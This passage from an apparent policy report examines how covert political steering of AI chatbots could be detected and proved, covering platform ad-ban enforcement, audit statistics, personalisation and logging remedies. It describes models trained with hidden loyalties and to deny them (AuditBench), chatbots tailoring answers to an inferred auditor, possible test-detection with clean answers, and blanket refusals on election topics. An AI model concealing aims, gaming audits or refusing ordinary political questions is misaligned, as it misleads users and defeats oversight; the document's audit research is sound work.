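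Political advertisements kept running without the labels the regulation requires. Political Capital, a Hungarian institute, found 181 advertisements by candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, on Facebook in January 2026. Meta had classified 19 of them as political and removed them, according to SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*.

*The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár et al., 2026) studied four Facebook pages that ran 662 advertisements in a single Hungarian constituency before the April 2026 election. All four used AI-generated videos, and the researchers couldn't identify who ran any of them. One page, called Dog Adventures, promoted a small joke party and attacked the main opposition party. Meta classified all 121 of its advertisements as political, but when one ended, the page nearly always posted the same video again by the next day. Some of the advertisements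 may have expired rather than been removed, since Meta's archive doesn't always distinguish the two. Even so, Meta let the page keep buying advertisements for the same videos for 50 days. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements that researchers reported to it, although they were substantially identical to ones Meta had taken down.

Before Cyprus's May 2026 election, researchers searched for the names of candidates and parties and found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms. Many had been bought through candidates' official accounts. Meta removed fewer than 1% of the advertisements while they were running. After the researchers met with Meta, 687 removal notices appeared within 30 hours (Carolan, 2026, *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*), so Meta could evidently find the advertisements when pressed. The project took two people about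 a month each.

Google enforced its ban better in Cyprus than in Hungary. The Cypriot researchers found only one advertiser breaking it and credited Google's checks on advertisers' identities. Meta asked buyers whether an advertisement was political but didn't check whether the buyer was a candidate. Checking advertisers before a sale seems to have worked better than judging each advertisement afterwards.

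These studies counted the political advertisements that ran despite the bans, so they can't show how many the bans prevented. Google also made comparison with earlier elections harder by deleting its archive of seven years of political advertising in the EU, according to AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025). The same analysis examined what advertisers in the October 2025 Dutch election had disclosed on a new industry website, and found that 22 of 65 campaigns hadn't reported which media they used.

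A chatbot developer that responded to a disclosure law by refusing to sell slanted answers would do less damage than a platform that dropped open political advertising, because voters lose nothing when a developer turns down a secret deal. The greater risk is that a cautious developer makes its assistant refuse to discuss elections at all. A ban that only the company enforces may also fail for the same reasons Meta's did. The European evidence suggests that outsiders should test whether bans such as OpenAI's work.

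### What exposed the cases, and what they cost

| Case | Main evidence | Outcome | Time from conduct to outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payola (Freed) | Payments to the disc jockey | $300 fine | At least three years |
| Armstrong Williams | A government contract, then recordings | $76,000 in proposed fines for stations; a warning for his company | Over three and a half years |
| Sinclair's cancer segments | Paid programming without a sponsor's name | About $13 million of a $48 million settlement | About four years |
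| Meta in Washington State | Incomplete answers to requests for records | $24.7 million, plus $10.5 million in costs | About seven years, with an appeal pending |
| Tenet Media | Contracts, transfers and private messages | Two people charged, no trial | Under a year |

Payments left records in every case except Meta's, where the violation was an incomplete answer. Audiences rarely detected a hidden sponsor by watching or listening. The food stamp posts are an exception, and a reporter noticed those only because the influencers had barely changed the wording.

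The penalties mostly look too small to deter a large company. Sinclair's proposed fine in 2007 was $4,000 per station, and nine years later its stations were hiding a sponsor again. Meta took in about $164.5 billion in 2024, so the $35 million judgment equals less than two hours of its revenue. But Meta stopped selling political advertisements in Washington after a penalty of only $200,000. A company may give up a small line of business to avoid the trouble of complying, even when it could easily afford the fines.

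Whether a fine deters also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer could make $1 million from a secret deal with the business federation and thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught. If it cares only about money, the fine has to exceed

$1,000,000 ÷ 0.1 = $10,000,000

At the FCC's standard $4,000, that would take more than 2,500 separate violations. One line in a system prompt could count as a single violation or as one violation for every answer it affected. If it affected a million answers, the fine would be $4 billion, which no court would be likely to uphold. A legislature should settle how to count violations in advance, perhaps by fining the developer for each day the instruction was in use and adding a multiple of what the sponsor paid.

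Fines cannot undo any effect that undisclosed political content has had on an election. Williams's programme about the 2004 presidential race aired that September, and the FCC proposed its fines three years after the vote. If a regulator learned of a hidden instruction to an AI assistant shortly before polling day, it would need the power to order a notice immediately, as Britain's Electoral Commission can order the removal of campaign material.

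### When there is no contract

The federation's secret deal would leave a contract and an invoice, the same kind of evidence as in the broadcasting cases, and probably messages about what the chatbot should stress. An accountant or engineer could expose the deal, and a newspaper could publish the documents, as USA Today did with Williams's contract. Prosecutors could then prove the breach without explaining how the model produced any particular answer.

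An owner who steers the assistant out of conviction pays nobody and needs no contract. The broadcasting record contains no comparable case because the rules don't cover owners' instructions. Emails might show what the owner wanted, as the messages about "the Russians" did for Tenet, but investigators would first need a reason to ask for them, and the things that prompted the older cases, such as a leaked contract or a suspicious payment, would mostly be missing. An owner can also give the order aloud to a single trusted engineer, who can carry it out alone.

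Washington State's law avoids part of this problem by punishing a failure to produce records. Meta didn't dispute that its answers were incomplete, so the state never had to prove who was behind an advertisement or whether it had misled anyone. If developers had to keep a dated log of every change to their political instructions, a missing entry could likewise be an offence. The regulator wouldn't need to show that anybody had paid for the change, or why someone had made it.

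Somebody still has to discover that an entry is missing. Washington's three requesters knew that political advertisements had run on Facebook because they could see them. A resident who asks a chatbot about the tax can't see a hidden instruction, so has no reason to request the log. Without a payment to trace or an employee willing to talk, the first sign of steering would have to come from the chatbot's answers.

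## Whether hidden steering can be detected and proved

Tests can show that a chatbot's answers lean politically, but a regulator still has to show that somebody intended this. Even a very clear lean is poor evidence of intent.

### How many answers an audit needs

A chatbot rarely answers a question in the same words twice, so one slanted answer is weak evidence of steering. Suppose an auditor suspects that a bank has told its help-desk chatbot to argue against a tax rise. She could ask the bank's chatbot the same question many times, starting a new conversation each time, and do the same with the underlying model without the bank's system prompt. Graders who didn't know which answers came from the bank's chatbot would then mark whether each one favoured the tax's opponents.

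If the plain model favours them in 50% of its answers and the bank's chatbot in 60%, the number of answers she needs from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 385

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

The number of answers needed depends heavily on the size of the gap. The hidden instruction in the first section's tax example raised the rate from 30% to 75%, which would take about 16 answers per group to detect. A rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 per group. Gentle steering is therefore harder to catch, although a computer can easily submit the roughly 3,000 questions required.

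The formula treats every answer as independent evidence. But if the auditor asks 35 questions 11 times each, the 385 answers reveal less about the chatbot's politics in general than answers to 385 different questions would. Testing many subjects also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if nobody has steered anything. The auditor should check a suspicious result with a second test, using new questions, before anyone makes an accusation.

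Researchers usually use other AI models to grade so many answers, and those models may have slants of their own. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) used two AI judges from different developers and checked their scores against human coding. Timoneda also counted refusals as results, because a chatbot that discusses one party's record but refuses to discuss the other's is slanted even if each answer it gives is fair.

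Outsiders often can't obtain the model without its hidden instructions, but they can compare its answers to questions that differ in one detail. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) did this in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, for example by changing "EU election" to "US election" and repeating both versions. They tested Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages and found major inconsistencies between languages in when the chatbots refused to answer. An auditor looking for partisan steering could swap the parties' names.

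Comparing a model's answers from different dates can show when a change happened, if somebody saved the earlier answers. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed models through an election season, collecting 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Regularly collecting answers in this way gives later investigators a baseline that the developer doesn't control.

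### Why a clear lean doesn't prove intent

The Dutch data protection authority found a very large lean in chatbots' voting advice before the October 2025 parliamentary election. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. It then compared their advice with the results of two established Dutch voting guides.

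*AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that the chatbots put either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The test used equal numbers of profiles for each of 15 parties, so an adviser that matched every profile to its own party would have put one of those two first about 13% of the time. Some parties almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

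The gap is too wide for a sample-size problem to explain. But four rival companies are unlikely to have secretly agreed to promote the same two opposing parties, and the authority blamed the way chatbots work. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a model places the voter on the left or the right and then picks a party that seems a safe choice for that side. This explanation fits the two large parties better than it fits JA21, a young right-wing party with less media coverage that the chatbots also recommended surprisingly often. In a follow-up study of the March 2026 municipal elections, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Erikson attributes this to a lack of information about local parties.

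Before the 2026 US midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked seven chatbots election questions involving 12 partisan websites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

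NewsGuard chose its questions with these sites in mind, so 48.2% is probably much higher than the rate for ordinary election questions. The ranking of chatbots is also uncertain. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 70.8% of its answers and Grok in 29.2%, but each chatbot gave only 24 of the 168 answers. By the formula above, a sample that small can reliably detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more, so we can't tell from it whether Claude, at 50%, does worse than Gemini, at 41.7%. NewsGuard also has an interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that labels such sources.

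The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributed the gap to the progressive networks having published far more during the period, but a regulator might take it as a sign that the developers favour Democrats.

In this case, it was the sites' publishers who intended to influence readers. Reporters at the Juneau Independent traced The Alaska Independent to a group called American Independent Media and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. Tracing a site to its publisher is sometimes impossible. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races. ChatGPT's answers drew on them, while Google's products avoided promoting them. This difference could reflect better filtering at Google as easily as politics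 at OpenAI.

A sudden change in one company's chatbot is more suspicious than a political lean that all chatbots share. But ordinary updates change political answers too. Timoneda found that two releases of Grok followed different patterns in whom they answered and what they said. During an audit by States United, a group that works on American elections, Google's AI search switched from writing summaries to listing links, and the change seemed more pronounced for election questions. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that when the auditors asked Google's AI why, it cited accuracy and making AI search easier to monetize. That reply is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible reason without any record of what its company decided.

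A calculation with invented figures shows how little a sudden shift proves. Say that 2% of updates contain secret political steering, that a steered update causes a clear shift 90% of the time, and that an ordinary update causes one 10% of the time. The chance that a clear shift came from steering is then

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

About five in six of the shifts would have an innocent cause. Collecting more answers would make the auditor surer that a shift is real, but wouldn't help show what caused it.

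Answers alone can sometimes reveal a deliberate rule, as Grok's nearly identical replies about South Africa did. Stanusch and colleagues inferred from Copilot's web page that Microsoft had added a separate layer in May 2024 to block answers about elections. A fixed refusal shows that somebody designed it, but a company may block election questions simply to avoid mistakes, so the regulator would still need evidence that the designer wanted to help one side.

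### When each user gets a different answer

Most auditors send their questions through an API, a connection that lets software query a model directly. This is cheaper than using the public chatbot, but ordinary users never see the answers it returns. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that the API and the chatbot can behave differently, and that companies often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) concludes that a model's test results through the API are not a reliable guide to its results in the chatbot.

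*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports an extreme example involving pseudoscience rather than politics. In November 2025, a version of Grok 4.1 scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the website for how strongly it endorsed a pseudoscientific claim. Three months later, the website score had fallen almost to zero, while the API score was still 75. An auditor who used only the API would have missed the change. The difference between the two scores also suggests that the company had changed something around the model, such as the system prompt or a filter.

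Personalisation makes auditing harder because there may be no standard answer to check. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, and the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that even with memory off, a model can often access a user's full name and approximate location. The Princeton team therefore tested real accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked election questions from their accounts. The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with it off.

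The researchers asked twice in each setting, which let them separate the effect of memory from ChatGPT's usual variation. They had two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rate each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without showing them which setting had produced it. Answers with memory on differed from answers with memory off by 0.12 standard deviations more than two memory-off answers differed from each other, or about a tenth of a point on the rating scale.

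An effect that small is unlikely to change many votes, and the analysis is preliminary. For audits, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Answers shifted towards each user's own party, so the shifts would largely cancel out if an auditor averaged over equal numbers of Democratic and Republican users. A search for open endorsements would also have missed the effect, since the judges counted only two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The answers were similar in sources and tone, and seem to have differed in emphasis.

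Timoneda found much larger differences by varying what the model knew about the user. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took every user's side, while Grok sided only with conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else, so an auditor posing as a moderate would have recorded that it refuses to discuss abortion. Because all the systems sided with the user on an uncontroversial topic, Timoneda concludes that they hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they lack the ability to take a user's side. That is good evidence that training or instructions shaped the behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic wanted conservatives in particular to get answers.

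A chatbot may even adapt its answers to the auditor. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test questions, but that the questions suggested a particular kind of asker and a preferred answer. Part of the common finding that models lean left may therefore come from models fitting their answers to whoever they infer is running the test. In *AI Pandering* (2026), simulated users with political personas talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccines. The users never named an ideology, but both chatbots adjusted to the views they inferred.

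Personalisation also makes covert steering easier to hide. A secret instruction might apply only to undecided voters in one state, and an auditor with a new account elsewhere would never trigger it. Stanusch and colleagues did much of their testing from the Netherlands with Dutch internet addresses, which kept conditions constant but couldn't show what users in other places saw. A developer might also detect automated tests and give them clean answers. This is harder to do when volunteers use their own accounts, but collecting their answers raises privacy problems. The Princeton participants could read every answer and hide any part of it before sharing it, and software removed sensitive information.

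Cen, a researcher on the 2024 election study, told Fortune that chatbots could begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question and then adapt later answers to the conversation. This would also help auditors, because more users would get comparable first answers.

### Searching for a hidden aim

If the steering happened in training, the system prompt may contain no instruction that reveals it, and an investigator has to question the model itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them further to make them less likely to admit the behaviour. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, which counted as a success if any was right.

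The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model and set the system prompt. The best method, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, reached 58%. However, it required the target to continue raw text outside the normal chat format, which companies don't usually let the public do. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models, but on the harder ones they made little difference or worsened the results. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. The best method succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour.

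These rates are too low for a failed search to clear a suspected model, and a successful one would be weak proof in court. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would wrongly accuse a model without one. A regulator also couldn't treat one correct guess in ten as a finding. The researchers knew that the behaviours were deliberate only because they had put them there. An investigator who found a preference for one party in a commercial model would still have to establish whether the developer had trained it in deliberately or it had come from web text.

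### What documents and insiders can prove

The text of an instruction is much better evidence. The wording of Grok's February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump showed its purpose, so no statistics were needed. A leaked prompt still needs checking, because a chatbot asked for its instructions may invent some. Invention is less likely if many users get the same text in separate conversations, and a company's confirmation, such as Babuschkin's, settles whether the text is real.

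Other instructions, such as Grok's later line about biased media, reveal less. Besides internal messages, investigators could look for test results showing that the company knew which side a change would favour and made it anyway. An employee can explain an unwritten order but may have a grudge or know only part of the story, so supporting dates and documents matter a great deal.

How much of this a regulator needs depends on the law. Brazil's ban and the US deception test don't require proof of motive, but a duty that depended on an owner's purpose would.

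Regulators often lack the power to ask for any of it. Van der Burgt said that neither the Dutch authority nor journalists could work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. The Dutch government said in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the EU's AI Act treats systems used to influence people's votes as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. It said national law offered too little to regulate other chatbots that people use as voting guides, so the ministry was talking to the companies.

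### Records that would make proof possible

The cheapest remedy is to require developers and operators to keep every version of their system prompts, with a record of when each version was used and which users it reached. A long prompt of 10,000 words takes up about 60 kilobytes, so seven years of daily changes would take up about 150 megabytes, less than many phone apps. A shop with a help-desk chatbot would only have to save old copies of one file.

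A change log would take more work because people have to fill it in. For each change meant to affect political answers, it should record who asked for it, who approved it and why. It should also cover search rules, graders' guidelines and training material, or a developer could move its steering out of the prompt. Staff may disagree about which changes count as political, so it would be safer to log every change to the prompt and search rules automatically and require written reasons only on listed subjects. Requiring a second person's approval would make it harder for one employee to act alone, and would leave two witnesses if the reason given was false.

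With these records, an auditor could run the old model with the logged prompt and compare its answers with those that outsiders had saved at the time. If 60% of the saved answers favoured the tax's opponents but only 50% of the rerun answers did, with at least 385 answers in each group, the log would probably be missing something. The regulator could then pursue the developer for incomplete records, as Washington State did with Meta. The rerun would have to use the same web pages and personal data, or none, since a difference in either could explain the gap. The developer would also have to keep its retired models in working order, which would be the main expense. Requiring this only for the largest assistants, and only for a year or two, would reduce the cost and still cover most election disputes.

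A dishonest company could rewrite its log before handing it over. To guard against this, the regulator could collect a hash of the log every day. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text, and it changes if anyone alters a word. The regulator couldn't read the log from the hash but could later use it to check that the log was the original. A hash can't detect entries the company left out from the start, so the regulator would still need the rerun and insiders.

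Whistleblower protection matters most for orders given aloud. Employees need to know that they can take a prompt or a message to the regulator without being fired or accused of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Giving them a share of the penalty, as the America First Policy Institute suggests, would encourage more reports, including some from people who simply dislike their employer's politics. A log would let the regulator quickly dismiss many of these politically motivated reports.

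Companies will object that these records contain trade secrets. A rival could copy a well-written prompt, and people who know a chatbot's safety instructions may find it easier to get around them. Both are fair arguments against publishing everything, but much weaker ones against confidential inspection. xAI already publishes prompts for Grok, so it would struggle to argue that every instruction is a valuable secret. The case for secrecy is stronger for graders' guidelines and the choice of training data, because they cost more to develop and reveal more about how a company builds its models.

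Officials could abuse confidential inspection by demanding records just because they dislike a chatbot's answers, as Missouri's attorney general did. A law could require a regulator to first persuade a judge that an inspection is justified, using a leaked instruction, an employee's sworn statement or a political lean that a second audit had confirmed. An audit could therefore justify a request for documents that might prove intent, even if the audit itself couldn't prove it. After the investigation, the regulator could publish any hidden political instructions it found and keep the rest of the prompt confidential.
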